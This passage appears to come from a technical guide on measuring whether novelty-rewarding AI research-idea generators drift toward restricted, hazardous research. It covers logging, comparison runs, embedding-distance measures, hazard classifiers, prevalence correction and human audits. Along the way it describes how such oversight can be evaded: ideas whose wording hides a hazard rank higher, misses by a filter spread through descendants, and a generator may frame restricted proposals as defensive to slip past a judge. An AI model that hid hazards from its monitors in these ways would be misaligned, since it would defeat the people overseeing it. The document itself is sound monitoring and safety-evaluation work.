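A score used to select ideas is no longer an independent measure of them. In the simplest case, a classifier removes every idea with a hazard score above 0.5, and the tester then runs the same classifier on the archive. The classifier flags nothing in any generation, whatever the archive contains, because it has already removed every idea it would flag.

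Reproduction makes this worse because a restricted idea that the classifier wrongly passes can become a parent, and its descendants may pass for the same reason. Over many generations, the search can accumulate the kinds of hazard the classifier misses while the classifier's scores stay low. The same thing can happen when a hazard score only lowers an idea's rank, since an idea will rank higher if its wording hides the hazard than if the hazard is stated openly.

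The measuring classifier should therefore play no part in running the system, and people should read a random sample of the ideas it passes. Under a comparable safeguard in the US policy, the independent review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers say their work is not covered. Using another company's model as the second classifier may not be enough. Marshall and colleagues found one top-tier theme on which most of the 52 models they tested answered every question. Answering a question is different from failing to recognise a hazard, but the result suggests that models from different companies can miss the same hazards.

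### What to log

A tester can recalculate a measure only if the system kept the necessary records. For each proposal, the log should contain at least the following:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Generation and parents | Tracing lineages, and finding restricted ideas whose parents were both permitted |
| Full prompt, including the archived ideas it listed | Checking whether earlier ideas led the model toward a topic |
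| Model name, version, date and settings | Separating a change in the model from a change in the archive |
| Novelty and quality scores, with the nearest neighbours | Testing whether restricted ideas received higher scores |
| Every refusal or rejection, with the stage and the reason | Counting raw proposals and finding out what the filter removed |
| Label, severity tier and version of the rule | Applying one rule to all generations |

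The entry for each refusal should record whether it came from the model or from a separate filter run by the model's provider. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose, the share of its refusals that came from such filters went from none to almost all. The provider can change a filter without changing the model, so the model's version number might not reveal the change.

A complete log is a hazard because it collects every restricted idea that the filter kept out of the archive. For security reasons, Vennis and colleagues chose not to store researchers' answers to the online Quickscan, but a drift study has to keep some record. Storing only embeddings and labels would protect the content, but nobody could then relabel the ideas under a corrected rule or check whether the classifier was right. A sensible compromise is to encrypt the text of rejected ideas, limit access to a few named reviewers,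 and delete the text when the study ends.

### Comparison runs

Let N be the restricted share of proposals in the run with the novelty reward, and C the share in the comparison run. The definition of drift then becomes

drift = (N late − N early) − (C late − C early)

The most direct comparison removes the novelty reward and keeps everything else, including the archive, the quality score and the filter. In The AI Scientist, for example, this means removing the instruction to differ from earlier ideas, the model's own novelty rating and the literature check. Removing only the rating would leave most of the novelty pressure in place. A run without any novelty pressure may also produce many near copies, in which case 500 ideas provide much less information than 500 distinct ones.

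A run with random selection chooses parents and admits ideas at random, but at the same rate as the main run. If its restricted share also rises, the scores are probably not the cause. The rise may come from a language model repeatedly rewriting and combining its own ideas.

The third comparison is a single-pass generator, which repeatedly sends the same starting prompt to the same model and keeps no archive. Its restricted share should stay flat, apart from chance variation. If it moves, the model or its filters have probably changed. This run should make the same number of model calls as the main run, because more calls give more chances of producing a restricted idea. But the same number of calls can produce different numbers of ideas. An archive system that uses four calls to write and revise each idea would produce 250 ideas from 1,000 calls, while a single-pass generator could produce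 1,000. The tester should therefore compare shares rather than totals, and compare waiting times only after matching the number of ideas.

Suppose the restricted share rises from 2% to 6% in the novelty run, but only to 4% both without the novelty reward and under random selection, while the single-pass generator stays at 2%. Then only half of the four-point rise is drift. The other half appears even when no score influences selection, so dropping the novelty reward would not remove it. An operator would have to look at the rewriting and recombination steps instead.

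All of these runs should cover the same days, with their calls interleaved. If the tester ran the novelty system in May and the comparisons in July, a change in refusal rates like the ones Marshall and colleagues found could be larger than the effect of the novelty reward.

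## Tracking movement with embedding distances

Closeness to the restricted region can change while every idea is still permitted, so a tester needs a way to measure it that does not depend on labels. Distances between embeddings provide one. The usual choice is the cosine distance, which for two embeddings u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

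### Preparing the ideas and the anchors

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one embedding model and keep its version and settings fixed for the whole study.
2. Rewrite every idea in the same short format.
3. Build a set of restricted anchors and a matched set of harmless ones in that format.
4. Embed everything and compute the distances for each generation, in both the novelty run and the comparison run.

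For the first step, a model saved on the tester's own computer is safer than a hosted one, which its provider could replace without notice. The settings include the maximum text length and any instruction submitted with the text. Some models expect an instruction such as "Retrieve semantically similar text", and *One prompt is not enough* (2026) argues that sensitivity to this wording undermines evaluations of embedding models. If the system computes its own novelty score from embeddings, the tester should use a different model to measure movement, so that the measurement stays separate from the system's selection of ideas.

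The second step removes differences in style. To compare human and agent code, *Can LLM Agents Discover?* passes both through the same summarizing prompt before embedding them. A drift study could reduce each idea to about 80 words on the question, the method and the expected result, in that order. Length and order matter because, as Davydov and colleagues note, retrieval systems tend to favour short documents and information near the beginning. The summarizing model might refuse to summarize some ideas or leave out what makes them hazardous, so reviewers should compare a sample of summaries with the originals, and the tester should count the refusals.

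Restricted anchors are short descriptions of research that reviewers have judged to fall under the written rule. They only mark a topic, so they need no technical detail. Each should be paired with a description of harmless, permitted research from the same field. For example, an anchor about making a pathogen harder to treat could be paired with one about finding which existing drugs still work against it. The near-boundary harmless questions in Marshall and colleagues' benchmark are a useful model for these permitted anchors. The two sets must be the same size, because an idea is more likely to closely match something in a larger set.

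The partners should come from the same field because distances mean different things in different fields. In a field with many similar papers, even a fairly original idea has close neighbours. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, correct for this with a score called relative neighbour density. They first compute an idea's average distance to its 50 nearest papers:

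ND(x) = (1/50) · [d(x, v₁) + … + d(x, v₅₀)]

The method then calculates ND for each of the idea's 100 nearest papers. The score is the percentage of those papers whose ND is no greater than the idea's. On a test that mixed computer science with medicine, the score separated recent papers from older, highly cited ones with an accuracy measure of 0.795, where 0.5 is guessing. The best comparison method reached 0.597. Without such a correction, distances to restricted anchors from biology and harmless ones from computer science could differ simply because papers in one field are more alike.

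### Four measures of movement

The first measure is the distance from the start. If the first generation has n ideas with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the starting centroid is their average, c₀ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, and a later idea x has moved

S(x) = d(x, c₀)

A run that starts from a single seed has no first generation to average, so the tester can instead average, say, 50 ideas drawn from the first prompt. The average of S rises both when the ideas scatter in all directions and when they all move the same way. The tester can distinguish these cases by computing d(cₜ, c₀), where cₜ is the centroid of generation t, because this distance grows mainly when the whole group moves.

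The second measure is the distance to the nearest restricted anchor. With R as the set of restricted anchors and H as the harmless set,

D_R(x) = the smallest d(x, a) over all anchors a in R

and D_H(x) is the same for H. Davydov and colleagues define the novelty of a generated text in this way, as its smallest cosine distance to any document in the training data. Here a small value is the warning sign.

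The third is a projection, which places each idea along the line from the harmless anchors to the restricted ones. If h and r are the averages of the two sets,

p(x) = (x − h) · (r − h) / ‖r − h‖²

An idea level with the harmless average scores 0, and one level with the restricted average scores 1. As an invented two-dimensional example, let the harmless average be h = (0.6, 0.2), the restricted average r = (0.6, 0.7) and the idea x = (0.9, 0.4). Then x − h = (0.3, 0.2) and r − h = (0, 0.5), so p(x) = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The idea is 40% of the way from the harmless average to the restricted one, and its sideways movement of 0.3 does not affect the score. But with hundreds of dimensions and few anchors, some direction will separate almost any two sets of texts, so the tester should hold back some anchors and check that the chosen direction also separates those.

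The fourth measure compares whole distributions. Suppose half the ideas move toward the restricted anchors and half move away. The average projection stays the same, although the archive has changed a great deal. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect such a change. It uses a similarity function k, often k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two groups of ideas X and Y,

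MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 · (average k between X and Y)

where the averages within a group leave out each idea's similarity to itself. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026), a paper on detecting fake news videos, uses this estimator to measure how far new topics differ from old ones. If the averages within the groups are 0.70 and 0.66 and the average between them is 0.65, then MMD² is 0.06. Two groups from the same distribution give a value near zero. The constant γ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance, so the tester should fix it before the run.

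| Measure | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start, S | Have the ideas left their starting topic? | Where they went |
| Distance to the nearest restricted anchor, D_R | Has any idea come close to a known hazard? | Whether it came equally close to harmless work |
| Projection, p | Are ideas moving from harmless toward restricted work within a field? | Movement in any other direction |
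| MMD | Do two generations, or two runs, differ at all? | How they differ, and whether it matters |

*Beyond frequency measures* (2026) uses such measures to look for changes in the meaning of terms in scientific writing. It compares each term's embeddings from two periods using the cosine distance between their averages, MMD, and other measures. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses MMD as a statistical test of whether two samples differ, and cautions that the result depends on how the samples are represented. Changing the embedding model or summary format could therefore change the result of a drift study.

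A distance is also hard to judge without a reference point. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared year-to-year shifts in the centroids of large web-text collections with the distances between different collections, and found that the shift within one collection could equal the distance between two. A tester could express movement as a fraction of the distance between two familiar fields, such as virology and bacteriology. Random samples provide a lower reference point. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) estimated the shift between 192 pairs of prompt collections and included 72 random-sampling settings for comparison. For an archive, the MMD between two random halves of one generation shows how much arises by chance.

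### Comparing restricted and harmless anchors

The following invented averages show why the harmless anchors are necessary.

| Measure | Early generations | Late generations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting centroid | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Distance to the nearest restricted anchor | 0.62 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Distance to the nearest matched harmless anchor | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.04 |

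The ideas moved as far toward harmless work in the same fields as they did toward the restricted region. The gap between the two anchor distances was 0.01 at both the beginning and the end, so the system spread out but did not drift specifically toward restricted topics. Someone who saw only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that the system had left its starting topic for the restricted region. If the distance to harmless anchors had stayed at 0.61, the gap would have gone from 0.01 to −0.03, and the whole movement of 0.04 would have been specific to restricted topics.

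The tester can include the comparison run by using the earlier drift formula with the average gap in place of the restricted share. A negative result means the novelty reward moved ideas closer to restricted anchors in particular.

The general movement still matters to an operator. A system that began in machine learning and has spread into microbiology may now produce restricted ideas it could not have produced before, even if it has no preference for them. Their share would then rise and level off, as in the even-spreading case described earlier. If the comparison run stayed in machine learning, the fall from 0.62 to 0.58 still counts as drift in closeness. The harmless anchors show that general spreading explains the fall, so keeping the system within its field would probably help more than penalizing hazardous ideas.

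Averages can also hide restricted ideas, which are usually a small minority. Suppose 500 ideas all lie 0.60 from their nearest restricted anchor, and 10 of them then move to 0.30. The mean falls only to 0.594, a change that is easy to overlook. The 1st percentile, the distance that the closest 1% of ideas do not exceed, falls from 0.60 to 0.30. Those few ideas matter most, because a single one can become a parent or go on to an experiment. The median has the same weakness as the mean, so a tester who reports it should also report the 1st or 5th percentile.

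Estimating a low percentile reliably requires many ideas. In a generation of 50, the 1st percentile is the distance of the closest idea, so one oddly worded text can determine it. Pooling ten generations gives 500 ideas and a more stable estimate. The tester should also compute the same percentile for the harmless anchors, since a system whose ideas spread out will usually produce some close to almost anything.

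### Agreement with human judgement

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* provides the most direct comparison between embedding distances and human ratings of how far an automated researcher has moved. Its agents worked on machine-learning competitions, and their work was divided into episodes, each running from a new plan to working code with a valid score. Three trained annotators rated 300 episodes from 0 (repeating an earlier approach) to 4 (reframing the problem), comparing each episode only with earlier ones in the same run. Their agreement was substantial (0.724, where 1 is perfect).

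The researchers then tried four distance measures on embeddings of each episode's plan and code. They also asked several language models to rate the episodes on the annotators' scale. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.732 | 0.675 to 0.781 |
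| Distance to the nearest earlier episode | 0.637 | 0.565 to 0.700 |
| Distance to the centroid of earlier episodes | 0.589 | 0.510 to 0.659 |
| Average distance to all earlier episodes | 0.503 | 0.413 to 0.583 |
| Cost of adding the episode to a similarity graph | −0.329 | −0.426 to −0.224 |

The graph measure added to the score for every link to a similar earlier episode, so familiar work scored high and the correlation was negative. Among the other three measures, the nearest neighbour did best, although its interval overlaps the centroid's. This supports using the distance to the nearest anchor rather than the average distance to all anchors. A correlation of 0.637 is high enough to track groups of ideas but not to judge a single idea. For large evaluations, the paper recommends using distances to find the closest candidates and then having a language model judge them. A drift study can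 similarly send the ideas closest to restricted anchors to reviewers.

Liu and Zhai (2026) test novelty metrics without human ratings in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. They took 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research and scored each paper's novelty against a pool of earlier work. They then changed the pool in a way that should make the paper look more or less novel, and checked whether the score moved in the right direction. The next table gives the share of papers that passed. Random scores would pass at most half the time. The table also includes the AI Scientist's literature check for comparison, which they ran on only three areas because of its cost.

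| Change to the pool | Nearest distance | Relative neighbour density | AI Scientist's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Add a paraphrase of the paper | 99% | 97% | 73% |
| Scatter a quarter of its claims, paraphrased, among other papers | 66% | 53% | 50% |
| Replace the pool with one from a distant field | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| Use a distant field instead of a neighbouring one | 90% | 59% | 61% |
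| Remove the papers that it cites | 59% | 79% | 64% |

Distances to the nearest text are therefore very good at detecting near copies and moves between fields, which is encouraging for tracking an archive as its subject changes. They are much weaker when a text overlaps with claims from several different papers. A restricted idea that combines two permitted topics might be hard to detect for the same reason, since it could slightly resemble several anchors without being close to any of them.

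Relative neighbour density scored only 59% on the benchmark's comparison between distant and neighbouring fields, mostly because both pools received the maximum score of 100. A measure already at its maximum cannot register further movement, so plain distances with well-matched anchors seem the better choice for tracking drift.

A second test by Liu and Zhai used 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the nearest-distance score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, the score did not change because another paper was already closer. The named work typically ranked eighth among the paper's neighbours, and averaging over about 20 neighbours would have included it in more than half the cases. A tester could likewise report the average distance to the five or ten nearest anchors alongside the distance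 to the nearest one.

Reviewers' own novelty scores were a poor standard. In a sample of 200 papers with very high or very low scores for technical novelty, the scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with nearest distance. But high scores matched acceptance and low scores matched rejection in 93.5% of cases, so the scores may reflect a paper's general quality more than its novelty. The annotators in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* had an easier task because they compared attempts at the same problem.

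Both papers test whether distances reflect novelty, but not whether ideas near hazardous texts are themselves hazardous. A study could test this by having reviewers label a few hundred ideas for hazard and correlating the labels with D_R and with the gap.

### How distances can mislead

**Similar topics can differ in hazard.** Defensive and offensive work on a pathogen or a software flaw uses much of the same vocabulary, so their embeddings may lie close together. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), on training safety classifiers, includes a prompt that makes the distinction needed here between a request about a sensitive topic, which is usually safe, and one that promotes or enables harm. General-purpose embeddings may blur this distinction. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) addresses their "negation blindness", a weakness in telling a statement from its opposite.

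*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) found that a model trained to attend to whether a text argued for or against a claim became worse at representing what the text was about. A model trained to separate offensive from defensive work might become worse at representing topics in the same way. It seems better to use embeddings to follow topics and leave judgments of hazard to classifiers and reviewers.

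**Wording shifts the vectors.** Liu and Zhai had a language model completely rewrite 1,000 titles and abstracts while keeping their meaning. The average cosine similarity between original and rewrite was 0.903, a distance of about 0.10, which is more than twice the movement of 0.04 in the invented example. Random differences in wording largely cancel out over hundreds of ideas, but if the system gradually adopts a different style, the tester will see steady movement even though the subject has stayed the same.

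**Text length also shifts embedding distances.** *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that Reddit comments by conservatives, but not liberals, became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and measured how similar the comments were to one another.

| Embedding model | Average similarity at 10 words | Average similarity at 150 words |
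|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | Between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length, with no steady trend | |

For BGE, length alone changed the similarity by 0.16, four times the movement in the invented example. In the Reddit data, the average length of conservatives' comments fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stabilized. As a placebo, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group or month. The difference between conservatives and liberals in the placebo data was still 81% of the reported difference. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant with any of the three models.

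Other work finds smaller effects of length or explains them differently. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 examples and found no correlation with length strong enough to alter cosine similarity. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lengthened texts by repeating a passage, continuing it or adding random passages. Adding random passages crowded the embeddings together most and repetition did so least, which suggests that mixed content matters more than length. The size of the problem probably depends on the model and the texts. For idea archives, mixed content may be the bigger concern, because recombination produces ideas that cover several topics. Such ideas could appear to move closer to every anchor at once. Matched anchors would cancel much of this effect, since it should change both anchor distances about equally.

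A common correction is to subtract the average embedding from every text, but Liu and Shu show that this can reverse a real effect if each vector is then rescaled to length 1. Comparing ideas within bands of similar text length is safer. Davydov and colleagues instead divide each similarity by the median similarity of human-written texts of the same length and field. A tester could collect ordinary research proposals to serve as the human-written texts.

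**Anchors cover only known hazards.** An idea for a new kind of weapon may lie far from every anchor and so have a large D_R. A fixed anchor set has the same weakness as a fixed list of agents. Adding anchors during the run can lower the distance to the nearest one but never raise it, so the tester has to recompute all earlier generations with the larger set and add a harmless partner for each new restricted anchor.

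**Distances measured before and after a change of embedding model can't be compared.** In Liu and Shu's data, two random comments had an average similarity of 0.111 with mpnet and 0.520 with BGE. A tester who switched from mpnet to BGE halfway through a series would see the typical distance between unrelated texts fall from about 0.89 to 0.48. Even with the same model, recalculating a map from the embeddings can cause problems. One novelty measure in Liu and Zhai's benchmark reduces the embeddings to a two-dimensional map, which it recalculates for every pool. It passed the distant-field test for at most 40% of papers in any area, but for 99% or more when Liu and Zhai used one fixed map for all pools.

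### Checks for each failure

A tester can run most of these checks on the anchors alone, before the system has generated anything.

| Possible failure | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Distances reflect topic but not hazard | Hold back pairs of restricted and harmless texts on the same topic, and compare D_R − D_H within each pair | The restricted text has the smaller gap in only about half the pairs |
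| The harmless anchors are a poor match | Build a second harmless set and track it as if it were the restricted one | The gap between the two harmless sets changes over the run |
| Wording moves the vectors | Have a language model rewrite a sample of early ideas in the style of late ones | The rewritten ideas move about as far as the real ones did |
| Length moves the vectors | Swap each idea for a random one of similar length from any generation, and recompute the series | The swapped series shows the same trend |
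| The anchors miss a kind of hazard | Remove one category of restricted anchors, and measure texts from that category against the rest | These texts are no closer to the remaining restricted anchors than harmless texts are |
| The embedding model has changed | Embed the same 20 reference texts with every generation | Their distances to one another change by more than rounding error |
| The result depends on one model | Repeat the analysis with a second embedding model | The gap moves in opposite directions |

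If the first check fails, the tester can still use the distances to follow the system from field to field, but not to claim that it is approaching hazardous work within a field. If the embedding model changes, the tester needs to embed every stored summary and anchor again with the new model and recompute the whole series, which requires keeping the texts until the study ends. The check on missing hazards can reveal only gaps that resemble a known category, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the ideas that lie far from both anchor sets.

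## Estimating the share of restricted ideas with hazard classifiers

Embedding distances can show which topics an archive is approaching, but not whether an idea breaks the written rule. To judge that, testers mostly use hazard classifiers, which make mistakes. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of restricted ideas that it flags, and its specificity is the share of permitted ideas that it passes. When restricted ideas are rare, a change in specificity of less than one percentage point can look like drift.

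### Choosing a classifier

A keyword list flags every idea that contains a listed term. It takes little compute and gives consistent results, but the share of ideas it flags depends heavily on how broad the list is. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tried three lists on the same collection of coronavirus papers, CORD-19. The narrowest removed 0.46% of the papers and the broadest removed 70.40%, a roughly 150-fold difference. Like a list of agents, a keyword list also misses hazards that its compilers did not foresee.

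Testers can save a copy of a trained classifier and rerun it unchanged, but general-purpose safety classifiers may not suit scientific text. *SOSBench* (2025) tests whether language models follow safety rules in six scientific fields. According to its project page, a judge based on GPT-5 agreed with human labels more closely than string matching, the OpenAI Moderation API, or the trained classifiers WildGuard and LlamaGuard did.

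A language-model judge that applies the written rule can explain its labels and recognise hazards that are not on any list. However, it costs more per idea, may refuse to process hazardous text, and can label ideas differently after its provider updates it.

A judge can also fail without warning. In a side test for *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) had three language models classify the same answers to biology prompts. One of them, Writer Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of the answers "non-responsive", while the other two gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5%. When the researchers read the affected answers, they found long technical texts. A tester who switched to such a judge halfway through a run would see a large change unrelated to the archive.

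Expert review is the most accurate method, but it is slow. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had doctoral candidates rate 173 language-model answers to hazardous science questions, with three raters for each answer. Rating took an average of 1.47 hours per answer, and each of two rounds of quality review added 0.62 hours. At that rate, 600 ideas would take about 1,600 hours. Labelling a one-paragraph idea as restricted or permitted should be much quicker, because the *SciHazard* raters had to check facts and work out whether a plan would succeed.

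### Screening in two stages

Testers can save money by running a cheap check on every idea and passing only the suspicious ones to a costly judge. Suppose that the cheap check catches 95% of restricted ideas and also stops 20% of permitted ones. The judge then confirms 95% of the restricted ideas it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the permitted ones. For the whole screen,

sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

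specificity = 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.98

If almost all ideas are permitted, the judge evaluates about 2,000 of every 10,000. It never receives the restricted ideas that the initial check missed, so that check should err toward flagging ideas, and a random sample of the ideas it clears should also go to the judge.

Li, Xiong and colleagues use a screen of this kind to detect refusals. A program first looks for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to" and counts any answer without them as a real one. If it finds one, a language model checks whether the answer still contains substantive technical content. The screen was right on 498 of 500 hand-labelled answers, and both errors involved technical content inside a long safety preamble. Refusals are easy to detect because they tend to use the same phrases, but restricted research ideas have no stock phrases, so a simple check for hazard will probably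 be much less accurate.

### Breaking the judgment into smaller questions

*SciHazard* also offers evidence on how to question a judge. It contains 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones that reuse the same alarming terms, spread over 12 disciplines. Li, Xiong and colleagues score the harm in a model's answer as

S = H · R · (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. E and N are both rated from 1 to 4. E is how close the answer comes to a workable plan, and N is how much the answer adds to what the public can easily find.

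To rate E, a language model writes a ten-item checklist from the question and search results, marks the items the plan would fail without, and checks the answer against each item. To rate N, it extracts up to ten technical claims from the answer and searches for each one. It then judges how hard the claims are to find and to combine.

The smaller questions made human raters more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' agreement was 0.811 for E and 0.768 for N, but only 0.568 for a single overall harm rating. When giving an overall rating, one expert might weigh a workable plan for minor harm more heavily than a vague plan for a catastrophe, while another might do the opposite. Agreement on the combined score was 0.832, but this slightly overstates the raters' consistency because H was the same for all three.

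Language models also improved. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, its agreement with the experts on E rose from 0.548 when asked for the rating directly to 0.764 with the checklist. The search for claims raised agreement on N from 0.397 to 0.722. *SciHazard*'s headline comparison is less convincing because the target was the experts' ratings combined by *SciHazard*'s own formula, which the older methods were not built to reproduce. On that target, *SciHazard*'s combined score reached 0.774, and the best of four older methods reached 0.407.

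Li, Xiong and colleagues also altered the answers to 200 harmful questions. When they changed critical values so that the procedures would no longer work, their method's score fell by 27%. Adding only safety warnings lowered that score by 4%, but lowered the score from an older method, StrongReject, by 54%. This matters for idea archives because a generator may learn to describe its proposals as defensive. A tester can check for this by adding a defensive purpose to known restricted ideas and seeing whether the judge still flags them.

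The severity ratings in *SciHazard* most resemble labels for research ideas. Three language models each answered two questions: how strictly existing regulations control the substance or activity, and whether the purpose is defensive, explanatory, dual-use or openly harmful. A fixed table turned the answers into one of five levels. The majority verdict matched the experts on 91.4% of 360 questions and was never more than one level off. A judge of research ideas could work the same way, with the written rule supplying the table, but the regulatory question would be harder to answer. *SciHazard* started from regulated substances and documented kinds of harm, so there was usually something to look up, whereas an idea that scores well for novelty may involve something no regulation covers.

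### Correcting the flagged rate

Let p be the prevalence, meaning the true share of restricted ideas, and let q be the flagged rate. Flags come from restricted ideas that the classifier catches and from permitted ideas that it flags by mistake:

q = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

Multiplying out the second term and collecting the terms with p gives

q = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · p

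and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags restricted and permitted ideas at the same rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when J is 0, because the flags then carry no information about prevalence.

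Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the values from the two-stage screen. As an invented example, suppose that it flags 2.5% of ideas in the early generations and 3.4% in the late ones. Then

early p = (0.025 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.88 ≈ 0.6%

late p = (0.034 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.014 / 0.88 ≈ 1.6%

The flagged rate rose by about a third, while the estimated prevalence almost tripled. The flagged rate rose less because most flags are false. Of 10,000 early ideas, about 57 are restricted, and the classifier flags 51 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,943 permitted ideas, which adds 199 false flags. About one flag in five is therefore correct, although the classifier labels about 98% of all ideas correctly.

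Sampling error can make the estimate negative. If the classifier flagged 1.8% of ideas in one generation, the formula would give −0.2%. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero, which is sensible for a single survey. When averaging over a series of generations, the tester should keep the negative values, because replacing them would raise the average wherever prevalence is close to zero and could hide a low starting point.

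The estimate is also less certain than the number of ideas suggests, because testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited set of ideas that people have labelled. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common confidence intervals treat both error rates as known. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty about them. Without small-sample adjustments, their variance is

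Var(p) = [ q(1−q)/n + (1−p)² · sp(1−sp)/m₀ + p² · se(1−se)/m₁ ] / J²

where se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of ideas the classifier labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of permitted and restricted ideas in the human-labelled set. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 500 and m₁ = 100, the late estimate of 1.6% has a 95% margin of about 1.4 percentage points. More than 90% of the variance comes from the uncertainty about specificity. Raising m₀ to 5,000 reduces the margin to 0.6 points, while labelling more restricted ideas would barely change it.

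### When error rates change during a run

The correction assumed that the classifier was equally accurate on early and late ideas. But late ideas in a novelty-driven system are supposed to be unfamiliar, and a classifier may wrongly flag more of them. Suppose that its specificity slips from 0.98 to 0.972. The late estimate becomes

late p = (0.034 + 0.972 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.972 − 1) = 0.006 / 0.872 ≈ 0.7%

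The upward trend shrinks from one percentage point to about 0.1 points because the classifier wrongly flagged an extra eight permitted ideas in every thousand. The next table shows what accounts for the flags in each case.

| For every 10,000 ideas | Early | Late, specificity still 0.98 | Late, specificity 0.972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged ideas | 250 | 340 | 340 |
| Restricted ideas among them | 51 | 143 | 62 |
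| Permitted ideas among them | 199 | 197 | 278 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 42% | 18% |
| Estimated prevalence | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Sensitivity can change too, and this could hide drift. If the classifier caught only 60% of restricted ideas in the late generations and specificity stayed at 0.98, the same flagged rate of 3.4% would mean a prevalence of 2.4%.

The literature disagrees somewhat about how far testers can rely on one set of error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the mix of cases changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on the true label. In an archive, this condition would hold if the number of restricted ideas of a familiar kind rose, but not if permitted ideas became harder to recognise as permitted. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a paper on disease surveillance, calls this condition "constant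 test characteristics".

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when that condition fails. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and two other models judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives Youden's J for each judge on each model's answers.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
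|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. When one set of error rates was used for both models there, the estimate ranked the weaker model above the stronger one with high confidence. A good hazard classifier should have a far higher J than these judges, and errors do less damage when J is high. But drift in an archive may be only one percentage point, so even a small mismatch in error rates matters.

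The same problem affects the comparison run. The novelty reward is meant to make ideas more unusual, so a classifier may raise more false alarms in the novelty run than in the comparison run. If testers use one set of error rates for both runs, they cannot tell these extra false alarms from drift caused by the novelty reward. They therefore need to measure the error rates again on late ideas, separately for each run.

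### Auditing flagged and unflagged ideas

Measuring specificity directly would require experts to label more than 5,000 permitted ideas from each period to reliably detect a drop from 0.98 to 0.972. Reading only the flagged ideas is far more efficient, because they include every false alarm. In the example, 42% of late flags are correct if specificity held and 18% if it dropped. A random sample of 100 late flags would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

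But an audit of flags alone cannot find restricted ideas that the classifier missed. The audit also needs unflagged ideas, with more of them taken from near the classifier's cut-off, where misses are most likely. The procedure for one period of one run is as follows:

1. Sort the ideas into groups by the classifier's hazard score, for example flagged, just below the cut-off, and well below it.
2. Draw a random sample from each group and record the size of the group.
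3. Mix the samples, and hide the score and the generation from the reviewers.
4. Have at least two reviewers label each idea under the saved version of the rule, and settle disagreements by a method chosen beforehand.
5. Multiply the restricted share in each sample by the size of its group, add the results, and divide by the total number of ideas.

The last step estimates prevalence directly and does not need the correction formula. Here is an invented audit of 10,000 late ideas.

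| Group | Ideas | Audited | Restricted in the sample | Estimated restricted in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 340 | 150 | 27 | 61 |
| Just below the cut-off | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 5 |
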